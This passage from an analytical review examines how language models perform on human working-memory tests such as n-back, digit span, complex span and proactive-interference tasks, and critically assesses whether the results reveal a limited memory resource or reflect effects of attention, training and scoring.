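A similar gap between one and two layers exists for the induction task, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and names the letter that followed it. After k, p, r, k, the answer is p. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that the size of a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence to solve this task. They measure size as the number of heads times vector length times bits of precision. With two layers, the size needs to grow only with the logarithm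 of the sequence length.

The proof does not cover n-back, where the distance is fixed. N-back does not strictly need a second attention layer, because in a model with a residual stream, a feed-forward network after the first attention layer can compare the two letters. Ordinary language models have all these parts, so the limit in the one-layer models comes from a design that leaves them out.

Recurrent networks offer a contrast because they compress everything they have read into one vector of fixed length, which limits what they can store. Gong trained an LSTM, an older recurrent design, with a vector of 32 numbers, and its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as n rose. With 512 numbers, d′ stayed at 7.9 or above. One would expect a decline caused by a storage limit to disappear in this way when the store gets bigger. But the d′ of a selective state-space model, a newer recurrent design, fell from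 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers. The decline can therefore occur without softmax attention, and a bigger store does not always remove it.

### Learning the solution

Even when two layers can solve a task, training may not find the solution. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks on a different memory test. Each symbol came with a register name and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The model had to output whether the symbol matched the last one stored in that register. For example, after "store 5 in A", "store 2 in B" and "ignore 7 in A", a new 5 in A is a match.

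In one layer, stored symbols received 86.8% of the attention and ignored symbols 0.4%. When Soni and colleagues gave a stored symbol the key it would have had with an "ignore" instruction, attention moved away from it and the model's answer changed accordingly. When they changed the query instead, attention moved to a symbol in the other register. The models had learned to do a memory task entirely through retrieval. The ignored symbols were still in the context, but their keys kept the models from selecting them.

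Adding a third register reduced accuracy to 95.4%, and training for twice as long made little difference. The whole sequence was still in the context, so the models did not have to store more. Soni and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning which symbol belongs to which register. Their explanation is supported by the finding that models that had first learned the two-register task exceeded 95% on the three-register task within a few passes through the data.

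The training task also affected what the models learned. When each register had its own set of symbols, models could do well without learning to keep the registers apart. These models got only 77% to 89% right on unfamiliar pairings of symbols and registers, compared with 99.7% for models trained on nearly all the pairings. A load effect can therefore come from what a model has learned, even if its architecture allows a better solution. However, the effect here was small, and a feed-forward network might have reduced it.

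The transformer architecture does not make the limit seen in large models unavoidable. The pretrained models in Gong's study have 6 to 48 layers, residual streams, feed-forward networks, and learned or rotary position codes, which are all they need to copy the letter from n back and compare it with the current one. But they learned from ordinary text, which probably seldom rewards comparing an item with the one exactly four places earlier, whereas the small models were trained only on this kind of comparison. A large model has to construct a method from the prompt, using heads that also serve other purposes. It may still give weight to the wrong letter, or retrieve the right one but not use it. Telling these errors apart requires measuring a large model's attention on the trials it gets wrong, so testing small models is not enough.

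## Span tests and whether storage alone has a limit

A forward span test is much less demanding than n-back, since the subject only has to repeat a list in order. If language models had a small internal store, they should fail once the list became too long for it.

### Copying a list

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a limit in six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Scores were averaged across 30 versions of each prompt, because small changes in wording and layout can shift a model's score. Every model correctly repeated at least 98% of the lists at each length tested, up to 50 digits.

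Wang and colleagues found the same in nine newer models, all of which repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly. Fifty people who saw the digits one at a time on a screen had an average span of 6.88. Telling the models to imitate a person in a psychology experiment did not change their spans, and reminding them that human memory is limited changed the spans of only a few.

An artificial limit worked better, bringing the spread of digit spans much closer to the human one. Wang and colleagues gave each model an external store with room for four entries, each with a label and a summary. The model read the material, wrote to the store, and answered from the store alone. An entry could hold any amount of text, so the store limited the number of chunks but not their size, much as in Cowan's account of human working memory.

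Smaller models do not always copy so well. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters and compared the results with published human data. The models repeated 75.0% of nine-digit lists correctly, while people repeated 32.7%. The human test adjusted list length to each person's performance, so probably only the better participants reached nine digits, and the figure for people in general would be lower.

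The same study included a test in which subjects recall a 16-word list five times. On the first attempt, models recalled 13.5 words and people recalled 7.2. With each further attempt, people's recall rose by about 1.5 words, while models' recall fell by about 0.3. The written list stayed in the models' context throughout, so repetition gave them nothing new to learn.

Hou and colleagues warn that scores obtained with the history visible are not estimates of capacity. A supporter of the capacity view could also say that copying a visible list bypasses whatever store the model has. De Langis's results still show that the models tested can keep at least 50 digits available for copying.

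### Reversing a list

De Langis's models found backward span much harder, as their results for 15 digits show.

| Model | Lists reversed correctly | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | cannot be estimated |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 90% |
| Qwen2 72B | 51% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 99% |

The last column assumes that each digit has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, so the chance of a perfect 15-digit list is p¹⁵. At 89% accuracy per digit, only 18% of lists would be entirely correct, so all-or-nothing scoring makes the failure look more sudden than it is.

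Scoring does not explain the difference between forward and backward recall, though. Llama 3.1 70B repeated about 99% of 50-digit lists correctly, which implies roughly one wrong digit in 5,000. When it reversed 15-digit lists, it got about one digit in 80 wrong.

By the usual criterion of getting half the lists right, the three larger models have a backward span of at least 15. Older adults averaged about five in one study, and younger adults would probably do somewhat better, but these models can reverse longer lists than most people.

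*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models, which repeated lists almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. An informal test by a forum user, described in *sergii's shortform*, suggests that the limit has risen as models have improved. Llama 2 began making mistakes after five numbers, Llama 3 could reverse 10 but not 20, and GPT-4 could reverse 20 but not 40. This evidence is thin, but it fits a limit that depends on model size and training better than one fixed by the transformer design.

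In CogBattery, models reversed only 61.1% of three-digit lists, while people reversed 96.1%. Limited storage is unlikely to explain these failures, since the same models could repeat most nine-digit lists. Some models may have repeated the digits in their original order, which would suggest that they ignored or misunderstood the instruction. Others may have understood it but made a mistake. The share of correct lists does not distinguish these errors.

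Averaged over all lengths, models were 41.9 percentage points more accurate at forward recall than at backward recall, compared with 4.7 points for people. This comparison may overstate the difference between models and people, because the human test was adaptive and such tests tend to keep accuracy similar in both directions. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap was 15.1 points larger than the human gap, compared with 37.2 points larger for all models.

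Wang and colleagues report near-perfect scores on reverse span, as on all their other tasks, whereas the other studies found that performance collapsed. They counted the longest list a model could reproduce in full, while de Langis averaged accuracy at a fixed length over 30 prompts, some of which may have worked poorly for a given model. This could explain a moderate difference, but it does not easily explain why Llama 3 8B was near-perfect when the closely related Llama 3.1 8B reversed only 18% of 15-digit lists. These two models also gave conflicting results on n-back, so differences in procedure probably matter in both tests.

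### Finding the next digit

For a language model, the hard part of reversing a list of digits is finding the right digit at each step. Writing from left to right does not by itself make reversal hard, because the whole list is in the model's context before it starts.

Suppose the list is 5 2 8 1 9, each digit is one token, and one more token marks where the answer begins. The table shows how far each digit is from the last token the model has read.

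| Step | Next digit when repeating | Places back | Next digit when reversing | Places back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The model can repeat the list by attending the same distance back at every step. To reverse it, the model has to attend two places further back with each step, because the answer grows by one digit while the target moves one place towards the start of the list. An attention head that attends at one fixed distance can therefore do the first task but not the second.

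The model could also search by content. Once it has repeated the 2, it can use the induction method to look for a position that follows a 2. An earlier layer can record at the 8 that the previous digit was 2, so the search finds the 8 and the model copies it.

When reversing, after writing 8, the model needs the 2 that came before the original 8. It can find the original 8 and copy the record of the previous digit stored there. It cannot simply mirror the method above by searching for a position marked "followed by 8", because it processed the 2 before reading the 8. Copying the stored record also takes two layers, so the architecture allows it, but the model must avoid selecting the 8 it has just written.

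Repeated digits make backward recall harder. About 70% of random five-digit lists contain a repeat, as does every list of more than ten digits. When reversing 5 2 8 2 9, a model that has written 9 and 2 must continue with 8, which comes before the second 2, rather than 5, which comes before the first. It can identify the correct 2 by matching both the 9 and the 2 to the original list, but matching the 2 alone is not enough.

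To repeat a list forwards or backwards, a model needs only one digit at each step and some record of its place in the list. Unlike a person reversing a spoken list, it does not have to keep all the remaining digits in mind. A shortage of storage is therefore a poor explanation for why models can repeat lists that they cannot reverse.

### Tokens, practice and interference

The way a tokeniser splits the list could produce a similar gap. If it splits 528197 into 528 and 197, the model can repeat the list by copying two tokens, but reversing it to 791825 requires information about the digits inside each token. However, de Langis put commas between the digits and sergii put spaces between them, so each digit was probably a separate token. Both still found that models did poorly on longer lists, so tokenisation is unlikely to be the main cause in those tests.

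Lack of practice is a more plausible explanation. Names, quotations and lines of code often recur in the same order, so ordinary text gives a model many chances to learn copying. People rarely write a sequence and then its reverse. Models could therefore learn an accurate method for copying and a poor one for reversing.

This explanation fits the failures at three digits, where there is little to store and few neighbouring digits to confuse. It also fits the finding that small transformers that had learned a two-register memory task quickly mastered three registers. But de Langis and Hou did not train their models on reversal, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. A better test would be to train a model briefly on reversing short lists, without changing its architecture, and then give it longer ones. If the gap disappeared on the longer lists too, lack of practice would be the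 likely cause.

*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* instead suggests that items interfere with each other while the model manipulates them. If so, a model can store the list perfectly and still fail to reorder it. In the example above, the model has to select 2 at step 4 while the neighbouring 8 and 5 and the digits it has already written compete for selection.

The share of lists recalled in full is weak evidence for or against this proposal. If interference causes the errors, wrong answers should often be neighbours of the target or digits the model has just written, and accuracy per digit should fall as the list gets longer and more digits compete. If accuracy per digit stayed constant, the model would fail more often on longer lists only because they offer more chances for a mistake. A model that had learned the method poorly could also confuse neighbours, so even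 a detailed count of errors would not settle whether interference is the cause.

The same study found that backward span correlates significantly with two tests of reasoning, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids). It proposes backward span as a plausible benchmark for the "working" part of working memory. The correlations make backward span useful to compare with reasoning, but they do not favour interference over lack of practice as an explanation, because almost any test of language models tracks general ability.

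### A second task between the items

In de Langis's version of operation span, the model remembered numbers instead of letters. In reading span, it judged whether each sentence made sense and then saw a separate word to remember. According to the reading span instructions, the model would have to recall the words after seeing two to six of them.

All six models scored 92% to 99% on operation span, compared with about 53% for people. On reading span, five models scored 92% to 98% and Qwen2 7B scored 66%, compared with about 48% for people. A model doesn't need to rehearse, so a second task can lower its score only in other ways, such as by adding competing text or distracting it from the instruction to remember. The sums in operation span contain numbers that the model could confuse with the ones to remember, but this caused few errors on such short lists.

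De Langis and colleagues note that the models' lead over people was smaller on complex spans than on simple ones, and conclude that extra processing can hinder retrieval in a human-like way. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the lead can be larger on tasks where people score lower. People score essentially zero on 50 forward digits, which allows a lead of about 100 percentage points, but they score 53% on operation span, which allows a lead of at most 47.

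Hou and colleagues got a different average result, with models putting 58.2% of letters in the right position, compared with 76.3% for people. Weaker models account for much of this gap. The 33 models that got at least half of the three-letter lists right averaged 6.6 percentage points above people, though this difference was not statistically reliable. The nine largest models averaged 14.3 points above people.

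Hou and colleagues also limited output on this test to 128 tokens, even for the three models that write out their reasoning first, which could have cut some answers short. The two human averages, 53% and 76%, come from different studies and scoring methods. "Above human level" on complex span therefore only has meaning for a particular version of the test.

### False alarms on ordinary letters

N-back was the one memory test on which the models de Langis tested did not clearly beat people. At 3-back, the models' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85%, and people scored about 75%. Larger models did not do consistently better. For example, Qwen2 7B got 99% right at 1-back, while Qwen2 72B got 78%. De Langis ran the larger models in a compressed form to save computer memory, which may have lowered their scores.

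Accuracy alone doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. In CogBattery's 2-back test, both people and models accepted lures more often than ordinary non-matches. But models accepted 32.8% of the ordinary non-matches, while people accepted 7.1%. Models accepted true matches only 4.8 percentage points more often than lures, compared with 36.7 points for people.

If a model remembered the letters but confused nearby positions, most of its false alarms should be on lures. False alarms on a third of the ordinary letters suggest that many models had a bias towards answering "match" or did not follow the rule. Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer every time. When Hou and colleagues left them out, the remaining models' false-alarm rate on ordinary letters was still 23.8 points higher than people's.

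Another 32 models accepted true matches reliably more often than non-matches, but 19 of them scored below 60% when matches and non-matches counted equally, where guessing gives 50%. Even among the nine largest models, which have at least 27 billion parameters, seven made more false alarms on ordinary letters than people did.

The test was harder than Gong's because the models got no practice and their own earlier answers stayed in the context, where mistakes could lead to more mistakes. The models also had to ignore case, so G matched g. This is easy for a person, but a model usually receives the two as different tokens and must have learned to treat them as the same letter.

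When the prompt included solved examples and correct earlier answers, the models Gong tested made errors that clustered on lures. Hou's results show that this pattern is less human-like without that help.

### Selecting from what is visible

De Langis also used tests that require hardly any storage. In the flanker test, the subject responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores those on either side. In B B C B B, the correct response is the one for C. People get 93% to 96% of such conflicting strings right, but the six models got 40% to 60%.

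De Langis and colleagues interpret this as weak control of attention. But the strings varied from 5 to 11 letters, so a model also had to work out which letter was in the middle. Models were much more accurate when every letter required the same response, which meant they could answer without finding the middle one. They may therefore have struggled to find the middle letter, much as they struggle to find the next digit in a reversed list.

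The Stroop test in CogBattery gives clearer evidence of distraction. Models had to name a colour from a written label and ignore a conflicting colour word. Conflict lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5% in models and from 97.6% to 92.5% in people. In 37.6% of conflicting trials, models answered with the conflicting word. In the nine largest models, however, conflict increased errors by only 4.3 percentage points more than in people, a difference that could be due to chance.

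Unlike span tests, card sorting requires the subject to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number. The subject is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Given instructions like those for people, the six models de Langis tested got 12% to 32%, below the roughly 33% expected from choosing one of the three rules at random for each card. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to keep a successful rule and change an unsuccessful one raised its score from 31% to 50%.

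The most recent choice and its feedback are often enough to decide the next move, so limited storage is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor scores. The scores instead suggest that the models failed to use the feedback they were given. De Langis also found no human-like correlation between memory scores and the flanker and card-sorting results. This is weak evidence that the abilities are separate in models, because the study tested only six models and several memory tests left almost no room for scores to vary.

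### What written reasoning changes

A model that can write before it answers could make reversal easier by numbering the digits. For 5 2 8 1 9, it could write 1:5, 2:2, 3:8, 4:1, 5:9, then look up the labels 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn. It would no longer have to find each digit by its distance, and repeated digits would have different labels.

The reasoning models in de Langis's study, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, did not consistently benefit in this way. Written reasoning did not improve reading span. It improved backward span in the weaker models, including Llama 8B and Qwen3 8B, but they remained well short of perfect. Most errors arose because the reasoning never reached an answer or included invented material. Some models kept repeating almost the same steps, although the task required little more than copying a short list in a different order.

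Reasoning greatly improved accuracy on the flanker test. On conflicting strings, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47% to 91%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64% to 98.5%. The models often wrote thousands of tokens to find one letter. On card sorting, the gains were small or absent, and some models exceeded a 30,000-token limit.

The CogBattery results are more favourable. Three of the 54 models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, wrote out reasoning before answering. They were the only ones to separate true matches from lures better than people did at 2-back, and the only ones to reach 80% accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally. Many larger models did worse, so size alone cannot explain this. However, three models are a small sample, and they may differ from the others in more than their use of reasoning.

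Wang and colleagues found near-perfect span scores in models with and without written reasoning, so a capable model can apparently solve these tests without writing notes. Where writing does help, it may do so by making the items easier to find, adding forward passes, or restating the rule. To separate these effects, an experimenter could let the model write the same number of irrelevant tokens, or supply the numbered list and ask for an immediate answer.

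## Interference tests and whether they reveal one limited resource

A longer list in a span test gives the subject more to remember and more items to confuse. Tests of proactive interference separate the two by adding only outdated items. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave such a test to more than 30 language models and concluded that models have a limited resource for resisting interference, much like human working memory.

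### The latest value of each key

Each prompt in their test names some categories, called keys, and then lists pairs of a key and a value. Every key keeps receiving new values, and at the end the model has to report the latest value of each. Here is a short list with three keys:

| Order | Key | Value | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visual art | mosaic | outdated |
| 2 | tools | chisel | outdated |
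| 3 | landform | dune | outdated |
| 4 | tools | ruler | outdated |
| 5 | visual art | fresco | outdated |
| 6 | tools | hammer | current |
| 7 | landform | valley | outdated |
| 8 | visual art | collage | current |
| 9 | landform | moraine | current |

The correct answers are collage, hammer and moraine. Wang and Sun count every value as an update, including the first, so each key here has three updates.

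The first experiment used 46 keys, each updated 3 to 400 times. At 400 updates per key, the model reads 18,400 key-value pairs, of which only the 46 with the latest values matter. The score is the share of keys for which the model gives the latest value.

Accuracy fell in every model, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of the updates lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. On their demonstration website, Wang and Sun give the example of GPT-4.1, which scored 100% at 2 updates, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. It lost about 7 points per doubling between 2 and 12 updates and about 11 between 12 and 400, so the line is only approximately straight. Most models reached zero within the tested range or were falling towards it.

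If the pairs come in random order, about 34 pairs follow a key's current value on average with 3 updates per key, and about 45 with 400. The current values therefore stay near the end of the text while outdated ones accumulate before them, so distance from the end does not explain the result.

Wang and Sun also tried listing all the updates for one key, then all those for the next. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a number of updates that differed between models, then dropped almost to zero. According to *PI-LLM Bench*, the test's download page, most models with fewer than 600 billion parameters failed after only 50 to 100 updates per key in this version. Distance does matter here, because at 400 updates per key, 18,000 pairs follow the first key's current value.

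### More keys and longer values

In the next experiment, each key had 125 or 350 updates, and the number of keys rose from 1 to 46. Accuracy again fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of keys. But more keys also meant a longer text, so in a companion experiment Wang and Sun always included all 46 keys and varied only how many the model had to report. The instruction named the keys to report both before and after the list.

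The accuracy curves were nearly identical with and without the pairs for keys the model did not have to report, so those pairs evidently did little harm by themselves. With text length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was close to 100% when it had to report two keys and below 5% when it had to report all 46. This is good evidence that text length alone does not cause the fall in accuracy.

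Wang and Sun then lengthened the values by joining words, as in AppleOrangeBanana, and updated each key 20 times. Every model scored below 40% once each value contained ten words. At forty words, nearly all scored close to zero, and the best, Grok 3, scored about 10%. People also recall fewer long words than short ones, which Wang and Sun treat as a further parallel with human working memory.

The models' errors changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the current one. With more, models gave values from much further back. With the most updates, many wrong answers came from the first few values of a key, and others had never appeared in the list. Wang and Sun compare this last change to a phase transition, which they say occurs when the resource runs out.

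### Model size and the endurance score

To compare models, Wang and Sun calculated an Interference Endurance Score, which is the area under a model's curve of accuracy against the number of updates, with updates on a logarithmic scale. A model that stays accurate through more updates gets a higher score.

They then tested whether model size and context window length predict the score. Size, grouped into four classes from under 15 billion parameters to 150 billion or more, significantly predicted the score (p = 0.005), but context window length did not (p = 0.89). Together the two accounted for 26% of the variation in scores among 30 models. Among models with context windows of about 128,000 tokens, the score was much more strongly related to size (rank correlation of about 0.82).

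The result for context windows is to be expected if the whole list fits in the window, since unused room cannot help. The result for size does not single out a memory resource, because larger models do better on most tests. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models of the same total size and often did worse. Numerical precision may matter too. *When Context Changes* (2026) cites Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's *Compress and forget*, which links storing a model's weights in compressed form to stronger proactive interference.

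### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately forget. Wang and Sun cite a study by Festini and Reuter-Lorenz in which instructions to forget some items reduced proactive interference. They tried five ways of producing a similar effect in models by adding text to the list of updates:

| Added text | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forget all earlier values of a key | gain of less than 10 points at 100 updates |
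| An instruction to focus on what follows | little gain |
| A statement that a new session is starting | little gain |
| A request to judge which part of the text matters | no gain |
| A fake question and answer, then a new user message | large gain |

The instruction to forget caused errors to cluster on the values just before it, perhaps because it repeated the name of the key and so drew attention to that part of the text. The instruction also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score. When asked to judge relevance, models correctly said that the answers were at the end of the list, but this did not make their retrieval more accurate.

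The fake exchange contained a request for the current value of every key and invented answers, then introduced the remaining updates as a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates as it was at 30 to 45 without it. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

The fake exchange helped even though it removed nothing from the context and added more text, which should have made overcrowding slightly worse. That is hard to reconcile with a store that has filled up. The exchange more likely helped by marking a boundary that the model could use to tell recent values from old ones. Wang and Sun compare it to a gate. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes their results to standard attention having no mechanism for selectively suppressing outdated entries. But Soni and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to give almost no attention to symbols they should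 ignore, so the design does not rule out selection. Selection is harder in Wang and Sun's test because nothing marks a value as outdated when the model first reads it.

### Similar curves and a common cause

Wang and Sun's main argument for a single resource is that accuracy falls in the same way whether they add more updates, more keys to report, or more words per value. They infer that all three draw on one resource, "analogous to a working-memory buffer".

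The shape of the curve is weak evidence for this, because attention can produce it without any supply to exhaust. Suppose that every outdated value of a key gets an attention score 4 below that of the current value, and that the model names each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. With N updates there are N − 1 outdated values, so the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−4))

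| Updates (N) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 12 | 83% |
| 48 | 54% |
| 197 | 22% |
| 400 | 12% |

Between 12 and 197 updates, the score falls by about 30 points each time the number of updates quadruples, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Dilution alone could not explain the fall in n-back, but it might explain this one because the number of competitors grows. Real models combine many heads and layers, so the example shows only that a fall of this shape can occur without a limited store.

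Longer values probably also lower the score because all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small error rates, as it does with reversed lists of digits. If a model got each word right 91% of the time, it would reproduce 39% of ten-word values and 2% of forty-word values. Most models scored close to this, but small error rates do not explain why some models' scores stayed level up to four words.

The experiment with a fixed text is the best evidence for a shared resource. Each lookup involves the same outdated values whether the model reports two keys or 46, so dilution by old values should not change. The scoring doesn't explain the fall in score as the model reports more keys either, because models get credit for each correct key separately. A model with the same accuracy on every key would keep the same score however many keys it reported.

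However, reporting more keys also makes the answer longer. A model that has to report 46 keys writes its last answers after reading dozens of its own earlier ones. An early mistake could then make similar ones more likely, as happened when researchers planted wrong answers in n-back and running-total tasks. A model told in advance to track two keys may also be able to process the pairs containing those keys differently as it reads them, but be unable to do this for all 46. That would be a limit on how much a model can prepare at once, which is closer to what Wang and Sun describe.

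An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by naming all 46 keys before the list but asking for only one at the end. If accuracy stayed low, the length of the reply could not be the cause. Comparing the accuracy of the first answer in long and short replies would also help.

If models draw on a single resource, extra updates and extra keys should trade off against each other, and a model that resists interference from one should also resist it from the other. Wang and Sun report that models that did well when the text grew with the number of keys also did well when its length was fixed, but those two experiments impose the same load in nearly the same way. A stronger test would compare models' rankings on updates, keys and value length after controlling for general ability.

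The results for the list with grouped keys are also hard to explain with a single limited resource. The list contains the same kinds and numbers of values, yet accuracy holds steady and then collapses instead of falling gradually. If outdated values simply used up a resource, their order should not change the shape of the accuracy curve so much.

### The comparison with people

Wang and Sun write that they compared models with people "on the same key-value retrieval task", and that human accuracy levels off as updates accumulate while models' accuracy keeps falling. Their paper describes no participants, procedure or human scores for this task, although *PI-LLM Bench* gives human accuracy as above 99% and refers readers to the paper for the protocol. The demonstration website gives a figure of about 100%, also without data, and invites visitors to try reading out the latest values.

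A person who can read the list while answering should score almost perfectly without relying on memory, by searching back from the end for each key. If the pairs appeared one at a time and then vanished, nobody with a capacity of about four chunks could be expected to report 46 current values. The 99% figure and the comparison with human working memory therefore seem to concern different tasks.

Wang and Sun base the claim that people level off on an earlier study, *Updating of working memory* (Oberauer and Vockenberg, 2009). In that study, people remembered several letters or patterns in different places and replaced them with new ones up to 20 times per trial. They made an update faster when a previously replaced item returned to its old place than when it appeared in a different one, so outdated links between items and places evidently lingered. The study used far fewer items and updates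 than the test for models, and this result concerns speed, so it cannot show how people would do with 46 keys and 400 updates.

Other experiments show that people's resistance to proactive interference depends on the task. Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues (*Control of interference during working memory updating*, 2011) found that constant updating in n-back prevents people from binding items firmly to their context, which makes them more susceptible to this interference. By contrast, Oberauer, Awh and Sutterer (*The Role of Long-Term Memory in a Test of Visual Working Memory*, 2016) taught people the colours of 120 objects before a memory test and found no proactive interference from what they had learned. People can also remove information they no longer need, and Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (*Removal of Information from Working Memory*, 2013) introduced a way to measure this separately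 from other parts of updating.

People's performance may well level off where models' performance continues to fall, because people can discard outdated items while a transformer's cache keeps them. To establish this, researchers would need to give people and models the same lists, both in a version that stays visible and in one that does not.

### First values and latest values

If one resource protects models against interference in general, it should also help them recall earlier information when later information competes with it. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested this with lists like Wang and Sun's, giving each of 46 keys between 3 and 300 values. Using the same lists for both questions, they asked for either the latest value, to measure proactive interference, or the first, to measure retroactive interference.

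Averaged over the 39 models with complete results, accuracy for latest values fell from 94% with 3 values per key to 3% with 300. For first values it was still 96% with 50 values per key, then fell to 73% with 100, 46% with 200 and 25% with 300. Chattaraj and Raj calculated an endurance score for each question, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values. Some of the scores were:

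| Model | First values | Latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 156.1 | 120.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 139.8 | 126.4 |

In people, new learning usually disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning, at least when the test comes straight after learning. Chattaraj and Raj therefore describe the models' pattern as the opposite of the human one. But they did not test people, and they note that more extensive early learning can reverse the human pattern.

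Part of the difference between the two questions may come from how easy the values are to locate. Chattaraj and Raj describe each list as 46 initial pairs followed by updates, so the first values apparently form a block at the start, with each key appearing once. A model can answer the question about first values from that block alone. The latest values may not be grouped this way. If the updates come in random order, the last 46 pairs of a long list contain the current values of only about 29 of the 46 keys, and the other current values appear earlier in the list.

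A cleaner comparison would keep the question and the target the same. *M³Eval* (2026), a video memory test, does this by joining two similar videos in either order and asking the same questions about one of them, so that only the position of the competing video changes.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the models' advantage on first values to the one-way flow of attention. Every later token can attend to the early ones, which gives early tokens more influence. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) supports the idea that one-way reading matters, but doesn't show that attention has to be the cause. After training on a recall task, a recurrent network that read from left to right strongly favoured the start of the list, while T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, did not.

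### Errors of different kinds

Chattaraj and Raj also argue from the errors that the two kinds of interference work differently. On questions about first values, 51% of errors contained no value and 46% contained another value of the right key. On questions about latest values, the figures were 43% and 56%. The more common error changes, but both kinds are common in both conditions, so this is a difference of degree.

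Chattaraj and Raj also compared where the wrong values came from, on a scale from 0 for a key's first value to 1 for its last. With three values per key, the average position was 0.72 for first-value questions and 0.12 for latest-value questions. Both averages moved towards 0.5 with more values. They take these positions as direct evidence of opposite biases.

Much of the pattern follows from the design. When the first value is correct, the only possible wrong answers are the second and third, whose average position is 0.75. When the third is correct, the average for the other two is 0.25. A model that chose among the wrong values at random would show nearly the same contrast, and would also approach 0.5 on both questions as the lists grew. Only the 0.12 suggests a real bias towards the first value.

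Values that never appeared in the list made up less than 1% of errors on either question. This conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that such answers became more common under heavy interference. The two studies used similar lists, so the difference may come from how they classified answers that were nearly right or hard to read.

When each key had 200 or more values, scores for latest values were often above 85% on one list and below 5% on another. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either early or recent values. Whatever the cause, it must affect a whole reply at once, because if the 46 answers succeeded or failed independently, with an even chance each, the score would rarely fall outside 35% to 65%. Scores would also swing this way if a model misunderstood the question or used the wrong format for a whole reply.

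### Reasoning models

Written reasoning did not reliably help models find the latest value. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions of the same models that reason before answering, and only Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra improved. They could test the reasoning versions only up to about 100 updates, because the models ran out of room for their answers on longer lists.

In Chattaraj and Raj's results, the six reasoning models did better than the others on first values, averaging 178 compared with 150, but worse on latest values, averaging about 55 compared with 91. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning strengthens early memories but does not help a model select recent ones.

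The low scores on latest values may come from missing or unreadable answers rather than interference. Both o1 and o4-mini scored 22.0, which is what a model gets if it is always right with 3 values per key and never right with 10 or more. Picking one of a key's ten values at random would be right about 10% of the time, so interference seems an unlikely cause of a sudden drop to zero on a list of 460 short pairs, especially since o1 could report the first values of lists 30 times as long.

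The newest models in the study, all released before 2026, had mixed results. GPT-5 did worse on latest values than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *PI-LLM Bench* also lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that fail. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to the maximum on both questions. An ordinary transformer can therefore answer accurately despite many outdated values, and the near-total collapse that Wang and Sun found in 2025 does not occur in every model.

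### What the two scores imply about a single resource

Across the 39 models, scores on the first-value and latest-value questions had a correlation of only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Chattaraj and Raj argue that the two scores would rise and fall together if they depended on a single memory capacity. Model size also predicted only the first-value scores, accounting for 49% of their variation, compared with 6% for the latest-value scores.

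Neither finding is as strong as it seems. The six reasoning models combine some of the highest scores on first values with very low scores on latest values, possibly because of failed replies. Without these models, the two sets of scores in Chattaraj and Raj's table correlate at about 0.48. The model sizes are also rough estimates, because companies do not publish many of them. For example, the table gives GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters, although their names suggest very different sizes. Some of the scores are odd, such as those of Llama 3.2 3B, which got 0% of first values right with 3 values per key and 76% with 300.

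A correlation of 0.48 would not establish that there is one limited resource either, since scores on almost any two tests of language models correlate because of general ability. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that their results could also come from one process with two bottlenecks.

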